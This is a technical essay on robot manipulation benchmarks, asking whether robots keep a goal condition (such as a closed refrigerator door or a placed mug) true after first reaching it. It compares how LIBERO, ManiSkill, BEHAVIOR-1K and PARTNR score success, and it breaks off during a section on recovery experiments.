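# Testing whether robots keep a goal condition true after reaching it

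## Reaching a goal and keeping it

Robot benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare the programs that control robots. A typical task is to make a change in a room, such as putting a bowl in a drawer, closing the refrigerator, or clearing the counter. The evaluator checks whether the robot made the change, and the success rate is the share of attempts that worked. In a household, people often want the change to last. Someone who wants the refrigerator shut wants it to stay shut, at least until someone needs to open it. Testing for that requires observing the door after it first closes, and a few terms that distinguish reaching a condition from maintaining it.

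### What a test records

The program that controls a robot is called its policy. It turns observations, such as camera images, into actions, and is now usually learned. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. In *PermVLA* (2026), a study of how to train VLAs, for example, the reference policy receives one image from a main camera, one from a wrist camera and a reading of the robot's own position. It predicts the next 16 actions, carries out the first 8, and then takes new observations. It receives no earlier images, so it has no memory of having succeeded, and what it does after a success depends on how the scene looks at that moment.

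An episode is one test run. It begins with a reset, which puts the robot and the objects in their starting places, and ends when the evaluator stops recording. Many comparisons use a simulator, a program that computes the scene's physics and so tracks every object's position at every step. Episodes also have a step limit. LIBERO is a widely used simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports that its default limits in LeRobot, a robot-learning software library, are just above the length of the longest training demonstration in each group of tasks. In the group with the longest tasks, this leaves as few as fifteen spare steps. If a robot reaches the goal late in such an episode, the evaluator has almost no steps left in which to check whether the goal condition stays true.

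The goal condition is a checkable statement about the world that the task asks the robot to make true. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) includes a prompt for an automatic success checker that gives two examples. "Pick up" requires that the object touches the gripper and no longer touches the table. "Put in" requires that the object touches the container and no longer touches the gripper. The "pick up" condition lasts only as long as the robot keeps its grip, while the "put in" condition must hold after the robot lets go.

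In a simulator the check comes down to arithmetic. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, a tool for checking robot behaviour against formal specifications, write each elementary condition as f(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the list of simulator readings at step t. For a drawer, f can be the position of the sliding joint minus the threshold beyond which the drawer counts as closed. If a task has several parts, the smallest of their f values decides, because the whole condition holds only when its weakest part does. The goal signal g(t) then follows directly:

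g(t) = 1 if f(x(t)) ≥ 0, and g(t) = 0 otherwise.

Most evaluations already compute something close to a full record of whether the goal condition holds over time. In the *PermVLA* experiments, the success check runs after every action the robot takes, so an evaluator would mainly need to save each result and continue the episode after the first success to get the full record.

Converting f to g loses information. A latched door and a door barely inside the threshold both give g(t) = 1, though the second is much more likely to be open a minute later. Mensah and Kress-Gazit keep the value of f as a "robustness score" for this reason, and they list "whether success persisted" among the things that a success rate does not show.

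### Achievement goals and maintenance goals

The distinction between reaching a goal and keeping it is older than learned robot policies. Researchers developed it in agent programming, the study of languages for software agents that store their goals explicitly. Much of that work follows the Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) model, in which a program stores information about the world (its "beliefs"), a set of goals, and the plans it has committed to. These mental terms are names for data structures and need not imply that the program has a mind.

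*Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) classifies the goal types then in use and expresses them in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. An achievement goal for a condition φ is written ◇φ ("φ holds eventually") and requires the goal signal g(t) to equal 1 at at least one moment. A maintenance goal is written □φ ("φ always holds") and requires g(t) = 1 at every moment of the period in question. If the period ends when another condition ψ becomes true, the goal is written φ U ψ, which requires φ to hold until then.

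Achievement and maintenance goals also differ in when the agent may stop. In *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010) define an achievement goal as achieve(S, F). The agent pursues it until the success condition S is true, or until a failure condition F shows that it should give up. They define a maintenance goal as maintain(C, π, R, P, S, F), where C is the condition to keep true. The agent adopts a recovery goal, R, when it believes that C has become false, and a preventative goal, P, when a prediction mechanism, π, forecasts that C is about to fail. The agent keeps the maintenance goal even while C is true and drops it when S or F becomes true, which may never happen.

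*Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, 2015) describes a Mars rover that must keep its battery at 30% or more while it explores a rock and a canyon. If the charge falls below 30%, the rover can stop and wait for its solar cells to recharge the battery. If it expects a shortfall, it can drive more slowly or put off some of its science. The goal lapses once the rover has explored both places, because the charge then no longer matters to the mission. Since "percent complete" is an awkward measure for a goal like this, the paper instead estimates how close the goal is to becoming irrelevant and, after a violation, how far the rover has got in restoring the condition.

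A robot that recharges only after a battery shortfall is doing reactive maintenance, while slowing down to avoid the shortfall is proactive maintenance. Later work takes this distinction from Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006), in *On proactivity and maintenance goals*. Reactive maintenance is much easier to build. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, add it with a small change to the rules for achievement goals, so that a goal the agent has met "re-appears" when something violates it. They also remark that almost all BDI platforms of the time handled only reactive maintenance. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2007) argue that proactive maintenance requires the agent to look ahead, so that it can rule out actions that would lead to a violation. If every way of reaching an achievement goal breaks a maintenance goal, the agent has to revise the achievement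 goal. For example, a robot might be told to fetch the milk and to keep the refrigerator door closed at all times.

Neither logical formula gives a usable pass mark for a household robot. Under □φ, a robot fails a ten-minute test if the door is open for one second, even if the evaluator opened it. For the reactive kind, van Riemsdijk and colleagues give □(¬φ → ◇φ), which means that whenever φ is false, it becomes true again at some later time. This formula sets no deadline, so a refrigerator that stands open six days a week satisfies it as long as someone or something always shuts the door eventually. People want a robot to do something between the two, and finding out where a given robot falls requires measurements of time.

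Most household requests also begin with the condition false, so they combine both goal types. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) calls this "achieve then maintain". Its example is a software assistant that books a meeting. The achievement part is getting the meeting into everyone's diary. The assistant should then negotiate a new time if a key participant drops out before the meeting takes place. Closing a refrigerator and keeping it closed until the end of a test has the same form.

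It is unclear how much of this applies to a VLA, since nobody writes R, P or π into one. In the 2010 definition both R and P are achievement goals, so reactive maintenance requires a monitor and the ability to achieve the condition again. A policy that can close a door has that ability, and it may not need a separate monitor. If it has no memory, a door that has come open again could look much like one it has yet to close. But the policy may fail to respond because the arm is now in a position that never came up in training, or because the cameras point elsewhere. Recovery in the BDI definition likewise depends on the agent believing that C is false, so an agent that doesn't observe the change won't recover. One way around the problem is to keep the goals outside the learned part. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024) describes agent programs that pursue goals extending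 over time and freely mix hand-written plans with policies trained by reinforcement learning. To find out whether a VLA maintains a condition on its own, testers can keep recording after it reaches the goal.

### What can undo a condition

How hard a condition is to keep depends on what can break it, and formal models differ on this. In Yadav and Sardina's model, the world changes only when an agent acts, so only an agent's action can break a condition. *Maintainability* (Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland, 2000) includes exogenous actions, which are events beyond the agent's control that can move the world out of the desired state. Household conditions require a model with both agents' actions and outside events, plus a little more, and they fall into four groups.

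Some goal conditions, once reached, stay true without further action from the robot. A cup on a flat shelf stays there until something moves it, so the condition holds even if the robot switches itself off after putting the cup down. Watching the scene for another ten minutes reveals little about the robot unless the evaluator moves the cup.

Other states decay without anyone acting on them. A refrigerator door on a slightly tilted cabinet drifts open, soup cools, and the rover's battery runs down. A robot that stops acting after it first reaches such a goal will eventually lose it. Proactive maintenance has its best chance with these states because their decay is often predictable. A robot can push the door until it latches, or turn on the heat before the soup is cold.

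A cleared counter is different, because other people use the kitchen. Someone puts down a bag, or the post arrives. The robot can rarely foresee such events and would often be wrong to prevent them, so mostly it has to react. What we can fairly demand of the robot depends on how often these events happen. Nakamura and colleagues imagine a mobile robot that must keep the space in front of it free of obstacles while an adversary keeps adding new ones. No robot can do this if the adversary never stops. They propose a weaker standard, under which the robot must get back to a good state if nothing interferes for long enough. They call this "k-maintainability" when the robot must recover within k steps. Their other example is a database that restores its own consistency after each outside update. The software blocks new updates until the repair is finished, but a robot can't block new disturbances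 in a kitchen.

The last group consists of states that the robot itself undoes by moving on. For example, it may set a cup on the shelf and catch the handle as it pulls back its arm, or clear the counter and then put the shopping there during its next task. The lookahead of Hindriks and van Riemsdijk applies most directly here, because the robot needs to predict only the effects of what it is about to do, not the behavior of people or hinges. This is also the easiest kind of loss to miss in a test, because an evaluator who stops recording at the first success stops before the robot has moved on.

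A real object can belong to more than one group. A refrigerator door can drift open, a person can open it, or the robot can leave it open after fetching milk.

### A refrigerator door, watched for ten minutes

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of score matters. A robot must keep a refrigerator door closed, and the evaluator records the door for 600 seconds. The door starts open, and the evaluator opens it twice during the recording. A deliberate change like this to the scene or the robot is called a disturbance.

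| Time (s) | Door | g(t) | What happens at the start of the interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–60 | open | 0 | recording begins |
| 60–200 | closed | 1 | the door shuts for the first time |
| 200–245 | open | 0 | the evaluator opens it |
| 245–400 | closed | 1 | the door shuts again |
| 400–415 | open | 0 | the evaluator opens it |
| 415–430 | closed | 1 | the door shuts again |
| 430–440 | open | 0 | the door drifts open |
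| 440–600 | closed | 1 | the door shuts again |

First-success scoring counts an episode as successful if the goal condition holds at any moment. The condition held at 60 s, so the robot succeeds regardless of what happened afterward. End-state scoring counts an episode as successful if the condition holds at the last moment. The door is closed at 600 s, so the robot succeeds on this score too. If the recording had stopped at 435 s, the same behavior would have failed end-state scoring.

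Both marks would be the same for a door that shut at 60 s whether it stayed shut or came open at 61 s and stayed open until 599 s. So neither depends on how much of the ten minutes the door spent closed, how many times it came open, or how long each opening lasted. Neither measures how well each closing held. The door shut at 415 s and was open again at 430 s with nobody touching it, perhaps because it had come to rest only just inside the threshold. The marks also don't reflect the cause of each opening. The evaluator caused two without warning, and the third was of a kind that a robot might have prevented.

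The goal signal also doesn't show what moved the door. Some refrigerator doors swing shut on their own from a small angle, and that could have happened at 440 s. To find out how much the robot contributed, the evaluator would need to repeat the test with the same door and the same two disturbances, but with a robot that does nothing after 60 s.

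## How current benchmarks decide that a task succeeded

Many benchmarks end the episode at the robot's first success, so an evaluator can't compare the robot with one that stands still after that success. Three design choices determine whether the episode continues and whether a later failure of the goal condition would be detected: when the success check runs, what ends the episode, and whether the goal condition must hold for some time before it counts.

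### When the check runs and what ends the episode

LIBERO runs its success checker after every control step and ends the episode as a success the first time the goal condition is true, even if the arm is halfway through a movement. *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) tested six general-purpose AI models on ten of LIBERO's longer tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. The models received camera images and moved the robot arm by calling a tool, and the checker ran 20 times per second of robot motion.

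The models could also call a tool named "done" to declare the task finished. LIBERO ends the episode as soon as its checker finds the task complete, so any "done" call is premature. The experiment can therefore measure how often a model declares success too soon, but not how often it would have recognised a real success. A model that shuts the microwave and would have left it shut gets the same score as one that would have reopened it a second later.

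*OpenRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, uses a similar rule for LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO, and for RoboCasa365, a collection of simulated kitchen tasks. Its evaluator checks the goal condition at every simulation step and keeps a success on record "even if the final state later changes". It also ignores the agent's claim to have finished.

ManiSkill, a simulator with a large set of manipulation tasks, has a different stopping rule. Its documented evaluation procedure is to switch off the setting that ends an episode at success, so every episode runs to its step limit. The software then logs success_once, which records whether the task was successful at any point, and success_at_end, which records whether it was successful at the final step.

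Other benchmarks measure success at the end of the trial. BEHAVIOR-1K is a set of 1,000 simulated household activities, many of them long and spanning several rooms. *ManiUnit* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes BEHAVIOR-1K's Q-score as the fraction of an activity's goal conditions that hold when the trial ends. If a robot puts three cans in the bin and one falls out, the Q-score includes only the two still inside at the end.

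Sometimes the robot decides when a trial ends. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 16 household tasks, in simulation and on real robot arms. In simulation, a trial stops as soon as the evaluator detects success. The real arms have no automatic success detection, so a trial continues until the model reports completion or gives up, an operator steps in, or the arm makes a protective stop. People then judge the result from video. The robot therefore has some time to undo a success on the real arms, but not in simulation.

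Astra succeeded in 20 of 48 trials in simulation and 22 of 48 on the real arms, so there is no sign that the extra time reduced its success rate. But three trials per task in each setting are too few to detect a small effect, and the two settings also differ in other ways.

Besides first-success and end-state scoring, some benchmarks use a holding rule of k steps, which requires the goal signal g(t) to equal 1 for k steps in a row. An episode that passes end-state scoring or a holding rule also passes first-success scoring. End-state scoring and a holding rule can give different results, for example when a door stays shut for a minute but is open at the end, or when it swings shut only on the last step.

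The stopping rule can erase these differences. If the episode ends at the first success, the last recorded step, T, is the moment of that success, and g(T) = 1 in exactly those episodes where the condition was ever true. First-success and end-state scoring then give the same success rate, whatever the robot would have done next. Knowing that a benchmark checks the "final state" is therefore of little use unless we also know what ended the episode.

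The table shows these choices for several benchmarks, including two covered in more detail on the following pages: the household tasks for a robot and a human partner in *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), and the puzzle and launching tasks in *Embodied Playground* (2026).

| Benchmark | When the check runs | What ends the episode | Must the condition hold for a time? | Description from |
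| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO, ten longer tasks | after every control step | first success, a limit on steps, calls or cost, or the model's own stop | no | Espinola and colleagues |
| LIBERO-PRO and RoboCasa365, as run in one study | at every simulation step | unknown | no | *OpenRUA* |
| ManiSkill | throughout, with a separate result for the final step | the step limit | no | ManiSkill |
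| BEHAVIOR-1K, Q-score | at the end of the trial | unknown | no, but it must be true at the end | Wei and colleagues |
| PARTNR | over the whole sequence of states | unknown | by default it must be true at the last step | Chang and colleagues |
| ManiUnit | over consecutive frames | a time limit of three times the average demonstration | yes, ten frames in a row | Wei and colleagues |
| LLM4Robot-Bench, simulation | during the trial | success, a defined failure, or the budget | only where the task requires stability | Yu and colleagues |
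| LLM4Robot-Bench, real arms | after the trial, from video | the model, an operator or a protective stop | only where the task requires stability | Yu and colleagues |
| Embodied Playground | on the final state and the history | the budget, or the agent's own stop | yes for some tasks, 0.5 or 1 second | *Embodied Playground* |

### Counting a success that doesn't last

Most researchers who use first-success scoring don't discuss what it leaves out. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit. It trains robot policies by reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error in response to a reward. The 40 tasks come from a real robot and four simulated benchmarks, including ManiSkill and LIBERO. An episode counts as a success if the condition holds at any time step. The paper states that the condition doesn't have to persist, that it counts "transient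 successes" such as briefly lifting an object, and that this matches earlier work in the field.

Each task typically had 20 test episodes in simulation or 10 on the real robot, and the success rate is the share of episodes in which the condition was true at any point. By this measure, the tested method reached at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks. The tasks include "Pick up the can" and "Close the drawer". A robot that lifts the can and then drops it counts as successful, and so does one that slams the drawer so hard that it bounces open.

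Their training method may well favour policies that keep holding the can after lifting it. At each step, a model estimates from the video how complete the task is, and the policy receives a reward in proportion to that estimate. Holding the can in the air for the rest of an episode should therefore earn more than lifting it once and dropping it, provided that the model's estimate is lower after a drop. The test episodes run for a fixed number of steps, so the data needed to check whether the policies learned to hold on should already exist, but the reported success rate doesn't use them.

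Without writing new software, ManiSkill users can measure how often a robot reaches the goal but no longer meets it when the episode ends. Every episode with success_at_end also has success_once, so this share is the success_once rate minus the success_at_end rate. If 90% of episodes succeed at some point and 70% succeed at the end, the share is 20%. However, for learning from demonstrations, where a policy imitates recorded examples, the documentation says that success_once is generally "the only metric that matters" and that research with ManiSkill typically reports it.

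The gap misses every loss that the robot repaired before the end. It also depends on speed, because a robot that succeeds at step 50 of 400 has 350 steps in which to lose the condition, while one that succeeds at step 395 has only five. A fast policy can look worse than a slow one for this reason alone. Still, a large gap would show that the robot often reached the condition and then lost it, which success_once can't show.

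One good reason to report brief successes comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed collection of recorded attempts. In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023), a robot has to bring a cube to within 2 cm of a target position and, in one of the two tasks, also to within 22 degrees of a target orientation. The paper defines success as having the cube at the goal when the episode ends, because reaching the goal for a moment is much easier than staying there. It also reports "transient success". An attempt that reached the goal and then lost it may still be useful for training, because a learning algorithm can combine pieces of several attempts.

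That reason concerns how useful a recording is for training. It doesn't apply to the score of a finished policy, because the person who wanted the cube at the goal can't combine pieces of several attempts.

### Conditions that have to survive later steps

The problem is harder to ignore in tasks with several parts, because the robot keeps working after meeting the early conditions. Some of those conditions should still be true at the end, while others have to become false along the way.

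*ManipScope* (2026), a diagnostic benchmark for manipulation, records success when the task's condition first becomes true, as LIBERO does. But in some of its ordered tasks, the robot has to place an object and then press a bell, and the press counts only if the object is still in place. The time between placing and pressing is therefore a short post-success window for the placement. Its length depends on how quickly the robot gets to the bell, and the benchmark doesn't check the object after the press. In another task, the robot has to lift a pot and set it on a pad. The evaluator records that the pot rose far enough, because the robot then has to lower it.

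PARTNR has the most complete system of this kind among the benchmarks here. Its 100,000 tasks are written instructions for a robot and a human partner in simulated houses, and each task has an evaluation program. The program evaluates the full sequence of simulator states using three kinds of statement, which Chang and colleagues call propositions, dependencies and constraints.

A proposition is a checkable claim such as "the plant is on the shelf". By default the program evaluates every proposition at every time step, but a dependency limits when it evaluates one. Suppose the instruction is to take a ball and a bat to the kitchen, set them next to each other, and then move them to the closet. The program checks "next to each other" only while both objects are in the kitchen. It checks "in the closet" only after both have been in the kitchen, because otherwise a ball that started in the closet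 would count as delivered before anyone moved it.

Constraints set how the propositions must come true. One type sets an order, for example that proposition 0 must come true at an earlier step than proposition 1. Another requires the same object to satisfy several propositions, and a third requires different objects to satisfy them. TerminalSatisfactionConstraint, the most relevant type here, lists the propositions that must be true at the last step of the episode.

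One example shows why the list of propositions that must be true at the end is necessary. The instruction is to bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them, and take them to the dining table. The list includes "filled" and "on the table" but omits "in the kitchen", which has to become true and then false again. First-success scoring on each proposition would pass a robot that spilled the water on the way to the table. An end-state check on every proposition would fail a robot that did everything right, because the cups would no longer be in the kitchen.

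On the form that human annotators used to correct these programs, every proposition must by default remain satisfied to the end of the episode, and annotators list the exceptions. This default suits most of the tasks, since only 6% involve moving the same object more than once. The formal definition is weaker than the form's wording because it only requires the proposition to be true at the last step. If the robot knocks a toy out of the toy box while carrying a plant to the shelf, and somebody puts the toy back, the task still succeeds.

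PARTNR's success score deliberately does not depend on who did what, so the human partner may have done the work. That makes sense for a benchmark of cooperation, but a test of whether the robot keeps a condition true needs to show what the robot did, and this score cannot show whether it did anything.

Rules this detailed are also easier to get wrong. A language model wrote most of the evaluation programs. Chang and colleagues inspected 100 sampled tasks of each of their four types and found that 92% of the programs were correct. For tasks about spatial arrangement, the most common mistake was putting conditions in the wrong time order, which affected 7% of the sample. Forgetting to mark a condition as temporary would be a similar mistake, and the program would then fail a robot that followed the instruction.

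BEHAVIOR-1K's Q-score doesn't need such a list, but it gives less information about the path to the final state. Wei and colleagues tested a system that combines two policies on the Picking Up Trash activity, running each of ten starting episodes five times. The system completed the whole activity in 12% of runs and had a mean Q-score of 26%. The conditions that were false at the end may never have been true, or the robot may have met them and then undone them. A check at the end doesn't distinguish between these failures, even though the first calls for better grasping and the second for more care with finished work.

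### Letting go, keeping still and holding on

Several benchmarks add a requirement that rules out the weakest successes. The most common is that the robot has let go of the object, as in the "put in" check described earlier. For example, Wei and colleagues require that the robot is no longer touching a soda can it has placed in a trash bin.

Contact alone can mislead, so Yu and colleagues define success in more detail. In their cup-nesting task, one paper cup must stand inside another without the robot's support. An open gripper that still traps the upper cup doesn't count as release. In their marker task, the marker must remain in the cup after the robot has let go and withdrawn the gripper. A check made as the fingers open would miss any disturbance the arm caused on its way out.

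Requiring the robot to release the object is wrong for some tasks. Yu and colleagues include one task in which the robot pulls the cap off a marker and another in which it holds a charger over a socket with the prongs aligned. The robot can succeed at both while still holding on, since the instructions don't include putting anything down, and it still passes if it loses its grip a second later.

Stillness is harder to specify than release. A stillness test is meant to exclude objects that are falling, rolling or sliding through the right place. Checking speed at a single instant isn't enough, because a bouncing object has no vertical speed at the top of its bounce. A refrigerator door may also be swinging open too slowly to exceed a speed threshold. But a strict test can fail good work, since a visor swinging on a coat rack may be secure. When the robot hangs a visor, Yu and colleagues allow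 it to swing and require no waiting time, as long as the intended branch carries it by its head opening.

The other common remedy is a short holding period. In ManiUnit, a trial succeeds if the goal condition holds for ten consecutive frames within the time limit, which would be a third of a second at 30 frames per second. *Embodied Playground* requires one second of stability for its Tower of Hanoi puzzle. For a Rubik's cube, it requires a new half-second of stability after the robot has put the cube back and released it. An agent that calls "finish" gets no extra time for objects to settle, so it can't rely on a wobbling ring settling after the call.

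*Embodied Playground* also has scenes in which the robot must launch objects at some targets while leaving others unharmed. In these scenes, the evaluator keeps checking for at least three seconds after the last required hit. This short window does cover the period after success, but it can reveal only damage from what the robot has already set in motion, such as a block that topples late.

Requiring a goal condition to hold for a set period helps exclude states that are true only momentarily. If a mug slides across a plate and off the other side, it may satisfy "on the plate" for a few frames, and a LIBERO-style check would end the episode at that point. A ten-frame rule would reject most such cases. But without a release condition, a robot can pass the rule by leaning on a door for ten frames. A door that nobody is touching can also pass, even if it will be open 15 seconds later. In the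 refrigerator example, the door shut at 415 seconds and drifted open at 430, so it would have met a one-second holding requirement.

Benchmarks that test each skill separately can also miss cases where a later action undoes an earlier goal. ManiUnit, by Wei and colleagues, restores the simulator to the middle of a long activity, lets the policy attempt one operation, and scores that operation by its own local goal. This allows later skills to be tested even when the policy would have failed earlier in the activity. But closing the microwave door and pressing its button become separate trials, so a policy that bumps the door open while reaching for the button can pass both.

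In the paper's microwave example, a policy that sees only the current image may also reopen the door after closing it. The robot sees the same closed microwave before loading the food, when it must open the door, and afterwards, when it must switch the microwave on. Only a test of the whole activity, or one that keeps recording after the door closes, could detect this error.

A benchmark could require a goal condition to hold for longer, even ten minutes, by changing only the procedure that scores each trial and leaving the goal as written. BEHAVIOR-1K states its goals in BDDL, a formal language for describing which objects must be in which states. Chang and colleagues decided against BDDL for PARTNR partly because it doesn't support evaluation that varies over time. Wei and colleagues did use BDDL, and put the ten-frame rule in the scoring procedure.

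Release conditions and short holding periods also do not show how much the robot contributed to the result. ManiUnit addresses this for one skill, sweeping mud off a floor. To decide which particles of mud a policy must remove, Wei and colleagues replayed a demonstration and compared it with a run of the same length in which the robot held still. The goal included only particles that disappeared in the demonstration but remained when the robot held still. They used this comparison to define the task before testing any policy, but the idea is the same as repeating the refrigerator test with a robot that does nothing.

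### The case for stopping at the first success

Stopping early saves money, a lot of it for some policies. In the LIBERO experiments of Espinola and colleagues, each call to an AI model produced about eleven control steps on average, and an episode could have at most 80 calls or 900 steps. An episode that succeeds at step 300 has used about 27 calls. Continuing to the limit of 80 would roughly triple that number, and later calls contain more text because each one resends the episode's history. They ran 1,800 episodes, so the extra calls would add up to a substantial expense.

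Watching for five seconds would take much less computation, adding 100 control steps, or about nine model calls. If the model outputs a signal that it has finished, the evaluator can keep the simulator running for any length of time without calling the model again.

For smaller policies in simulation, stopping a run at success may save no time. ManiSkill's recommended procedure runs many copies of a task in parallel, 64 in its example, and all of them end at the same step, so a copy that succeeds early keeps running anyway. On a real robot, watching after success does add time. A ten-minute watch after each of the 22 successes that Yu and colleagues recorded on their real arms would have taken more than three and a half hours. That is a reason to watch only some of the successes, or to watch for less time, but it hardly justifies watching none of them.

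Recording past the first success doesn't prevent comparison with older results, because it can't change what happened before that success. An evaluator can report the old number and the new ones from the same runs. *OpenRUA* already logs the first successful step and its time. The evaluator only needs to keep the old step limit for the old number, so that a success after that limit doesn't count towards it.

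Not testing what happens after success is easier to justify on benchmarks where robots rarely succeed. According to Wei and colleagues, the winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge completed 12.4% of its tasks on the held-out test set. At that rate, a hundred episodes give about twelve successes, which is too few to say much about what follows, so it is reasonable to work on reaching the goal first. On LIBERO, however, one policy that they cite succeeds 95.7% of the time. Nearly every episode would therefore provide a chance to observe what happens after success, while the success rate has almost no room left to separate good policies from better ones.

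Testing a policy past the end of a task may be unfair if it learned from demonstrations that stop there, because it has never seen what to do next. This may be part of why ManiSkill's documentation recommends success_once, though it gives no reason. But a robot in a kitchen has no success checker to switch it off at the right moment. LIBERO's evaluator stops the robot when it reaches the goal and counts the episode as a success. How much this matters depends on how often policies undo their own work when nothing stops them, which Mensah and Kress-Gazit have begun to measure by rerunning LIBERO successes.

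The most serious argument for checking only that the robot reached the goal condition is that the instruction requires nothing more. "Close the drawer" doesn't mean that the robot should also guard it. Yu and colleagues follow this principle when they write success criteria that add no steps beyond the instruction. The principle is sound, and it rules out failing a robot because someone else opened the drawer a minute later. If a test requires the robot to restore the condition, the instruction has to include that.

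But the argument doesn't justify stopping at the first moment of success. Someone who asks for a closed drawer would not accept one that bounced open at once, or one that the robot pulled open again for no purpose. So even the plain instruction is reason to keep watching until the robot has let go, withdrawn its arm and come to rest, and the objects have settled.

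## What happens when recording continues after success

The simplest way to test whether the goal condition stays true is to turn off the rule that ends the episode at success. The policy keeps acting on the same task, with no disturbance to the scene, while the checker keeps computing the goal signal g(t). If g(t) drops back to 0, either the robot's movements broke the condition or the objects settled or slipped by themselves, since nothing else in the scene can act.

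Few researchers have published results from tests that keep recording after success. The reported share of successes later lost ranges from almost none to about two-thirds, so it matters what each robot was doing when the checker first detected success and whether it could still move afterwards.

### One more second with two mugs

Mensah and Kress-Gazit ran this test on a LIBERO task in which the robot must put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow and white mug on the right plate. The checker reports success when each mug touches its plate, with the mug's centre higher than the plate's centre and less than 30 mm from it horizontally. OpenVLA-OFT, a publicly released VLA, succeeded in 47 of 50 runs. Mensah and Kress-Gazit reran those 47 and let the policy act for 20 more control steps, or one second, after the first success. Each rerun reproduced the recorded simulator states exactly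 up to that point, so the extra second shows what the policy would have done if LIBERO hadn't stopped it.

The goal condition held for the full second after success in 16 of the 47 runs, or 34%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard uncertainty range for proportions from small samples, is about 22% to 48%. Even at the top of that range, the condition would fail within a second in more than half of this policy's successes on this task.

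In trial 37, for example, the mug was touching the plate at the first success, but the gripper was still holding it. The robot then lifted the mug again by 26.5 mm. LIBERO's rule for this task doesn't require the robot to let go, so the first touch counted as a finished placement.

The other 31 runs aren't necessarily all failed placements. The robot may have set some of the mugs down properly a moment later, and Mensah and Kress-Gazit don't report how many runs met the goal again. Some breaks may also be tiny. A mug that slides from 29 mm to 31 mm off centre breaks the condition, though nobody would notice the difference. On the same task, Mensah and Kress-Gazit looked at five runs that the benchmark had marked as failures for π0.5, another VLA. All five were within 4 mm of the threshold, with both mugs resting on their plates.

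Requiring the condition to hold throughout is strict, because a single bad step out of twenty fails the run. Another case in the same paper shows how much allowing brief violations can change the count. The robot had to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and π0.5 in all 50. Mensah and Kress-Gazit checked whether the contact force on the robot ever exceeded 140 newtons, a limit based on a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. It did in 42 of OpenVLA-OFT's successes and 47 of π0.5's, each time while a finger pressed the stove button. They then allowed forces up to 280 newtons, as long as the force fell below 140 again within half a second. OpenVLA-OFT failed this looser check in 15 runs and π0.5 in 12, mostly because of long presses. A similar allowance for the mugs would separate a brief wobble from a mug that the robot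 carries away.

The bigger limitation is that the result comes from one policy on one task, watched for one second. Mensah and Kress-Gazit present it as a case study of what their tool can find, so there is no reason to think the task is typical.

*Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 VLA configurations on 40 LIBERO tasks, gives a hint about other tasks. In control runs with an unchanged instruction, OpenVLA-OFT met the goal at the end in 98.0% of runs on tasks that involve placing a named object. It did so in 55.3% of runs on a group of longer tasks about where one object goes relative to another, which seem closest to the two-mug task. This gap would fit a policy that leaves simple placements alone but undoes more complicated ones, or equally one that just fails harder tasks more often. It also isn't clear whether these control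 runs continued after success.

### Losing a stacked cube

*Keypose or Dense?* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded for longer after success while comparing two ways to represent a robot's actions. In its main task, from ManiSkill, a robot arm picks up a cube and stacks it on another. The policies predict actions for 50 steps, carry out the first 8, and then take new observations. In the "dense" version, each predicted action is the target for one control step, so the policy copies the demonstrated motion. In the "keypose" version, each is the pose at which the current stage of the task ends, such as the end of the lift, and a simple controller moves the arm towards it at a capped speed.

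The test of lasting success used six keypose policies and six dense policies, trained on 100 demonstrations. Each episode lasted 200 steps, or ten seconds. The keypose policies lost success in 27.6% of the episodes in which they had reached it, compared with 10.3% for the dense policies.

This is enough to change which method looks better. Keypose leads by 83.6% to 79.7% on first-success scoring, averaged over twelve policies of each type, but trails by 61.1% to 71.2% on end-state scoring for the six.

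Speed explains only a small part of the difference. The median first success comes at step 70 for the keypose policies and step 102 for the dense policies, so the keypose policies typically have about 130 steps left in which they could lose the cube, compared with 98 for the dense policies. If the dense policies lost cubes at a steady rate, 32 more steps would raise their losses from 10.3% to about 13%.

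Ge and colleagues then added a learned stop to both types. For each of the 50 entries, the policy also predicts whether that step comes after the end of the demonstrated task. If the predicted end falls within the next eight steps, the robot carries out the steps before it and then stops. The software requests no more actions from the policy, and the motors keep their last targets.

With the learned stop, success held to the end of the episode rose from 61.1% to 77.2% for keypose and from 71.2% to 77.4% for dense. This left the two types about level, though keypose still led on first-success scoring, 84.6% to 79.5%. By these figures, keypose still lost about 9% of its successes and dense about 3%. The stop removed roughly two-thirds of the keypose losses and three-quarters of the dense ones without making the robots reach the goal less often.

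That is strong evidence that most of these losses came from robots that kept moving. But it comes from a single simulated task, with demonstrations from a scripted program. A robot that learns to stop also has to recognise that the task is finished, which may be harder in a cluttered kitchen than with two cubes on a table.

### Eight runs out of 4,545

A third set of results, from *DiMuRe* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), looks different. The researchers studied how robots recover when a disturbance interrupts a LIBERO task. The robots followed 30 fixed programs, some with added recovery routines, instead of relying on a learned policy for the whole task. After each run, the researchers checked the goal condition once more and compared the result with LIBERO's own success signal.

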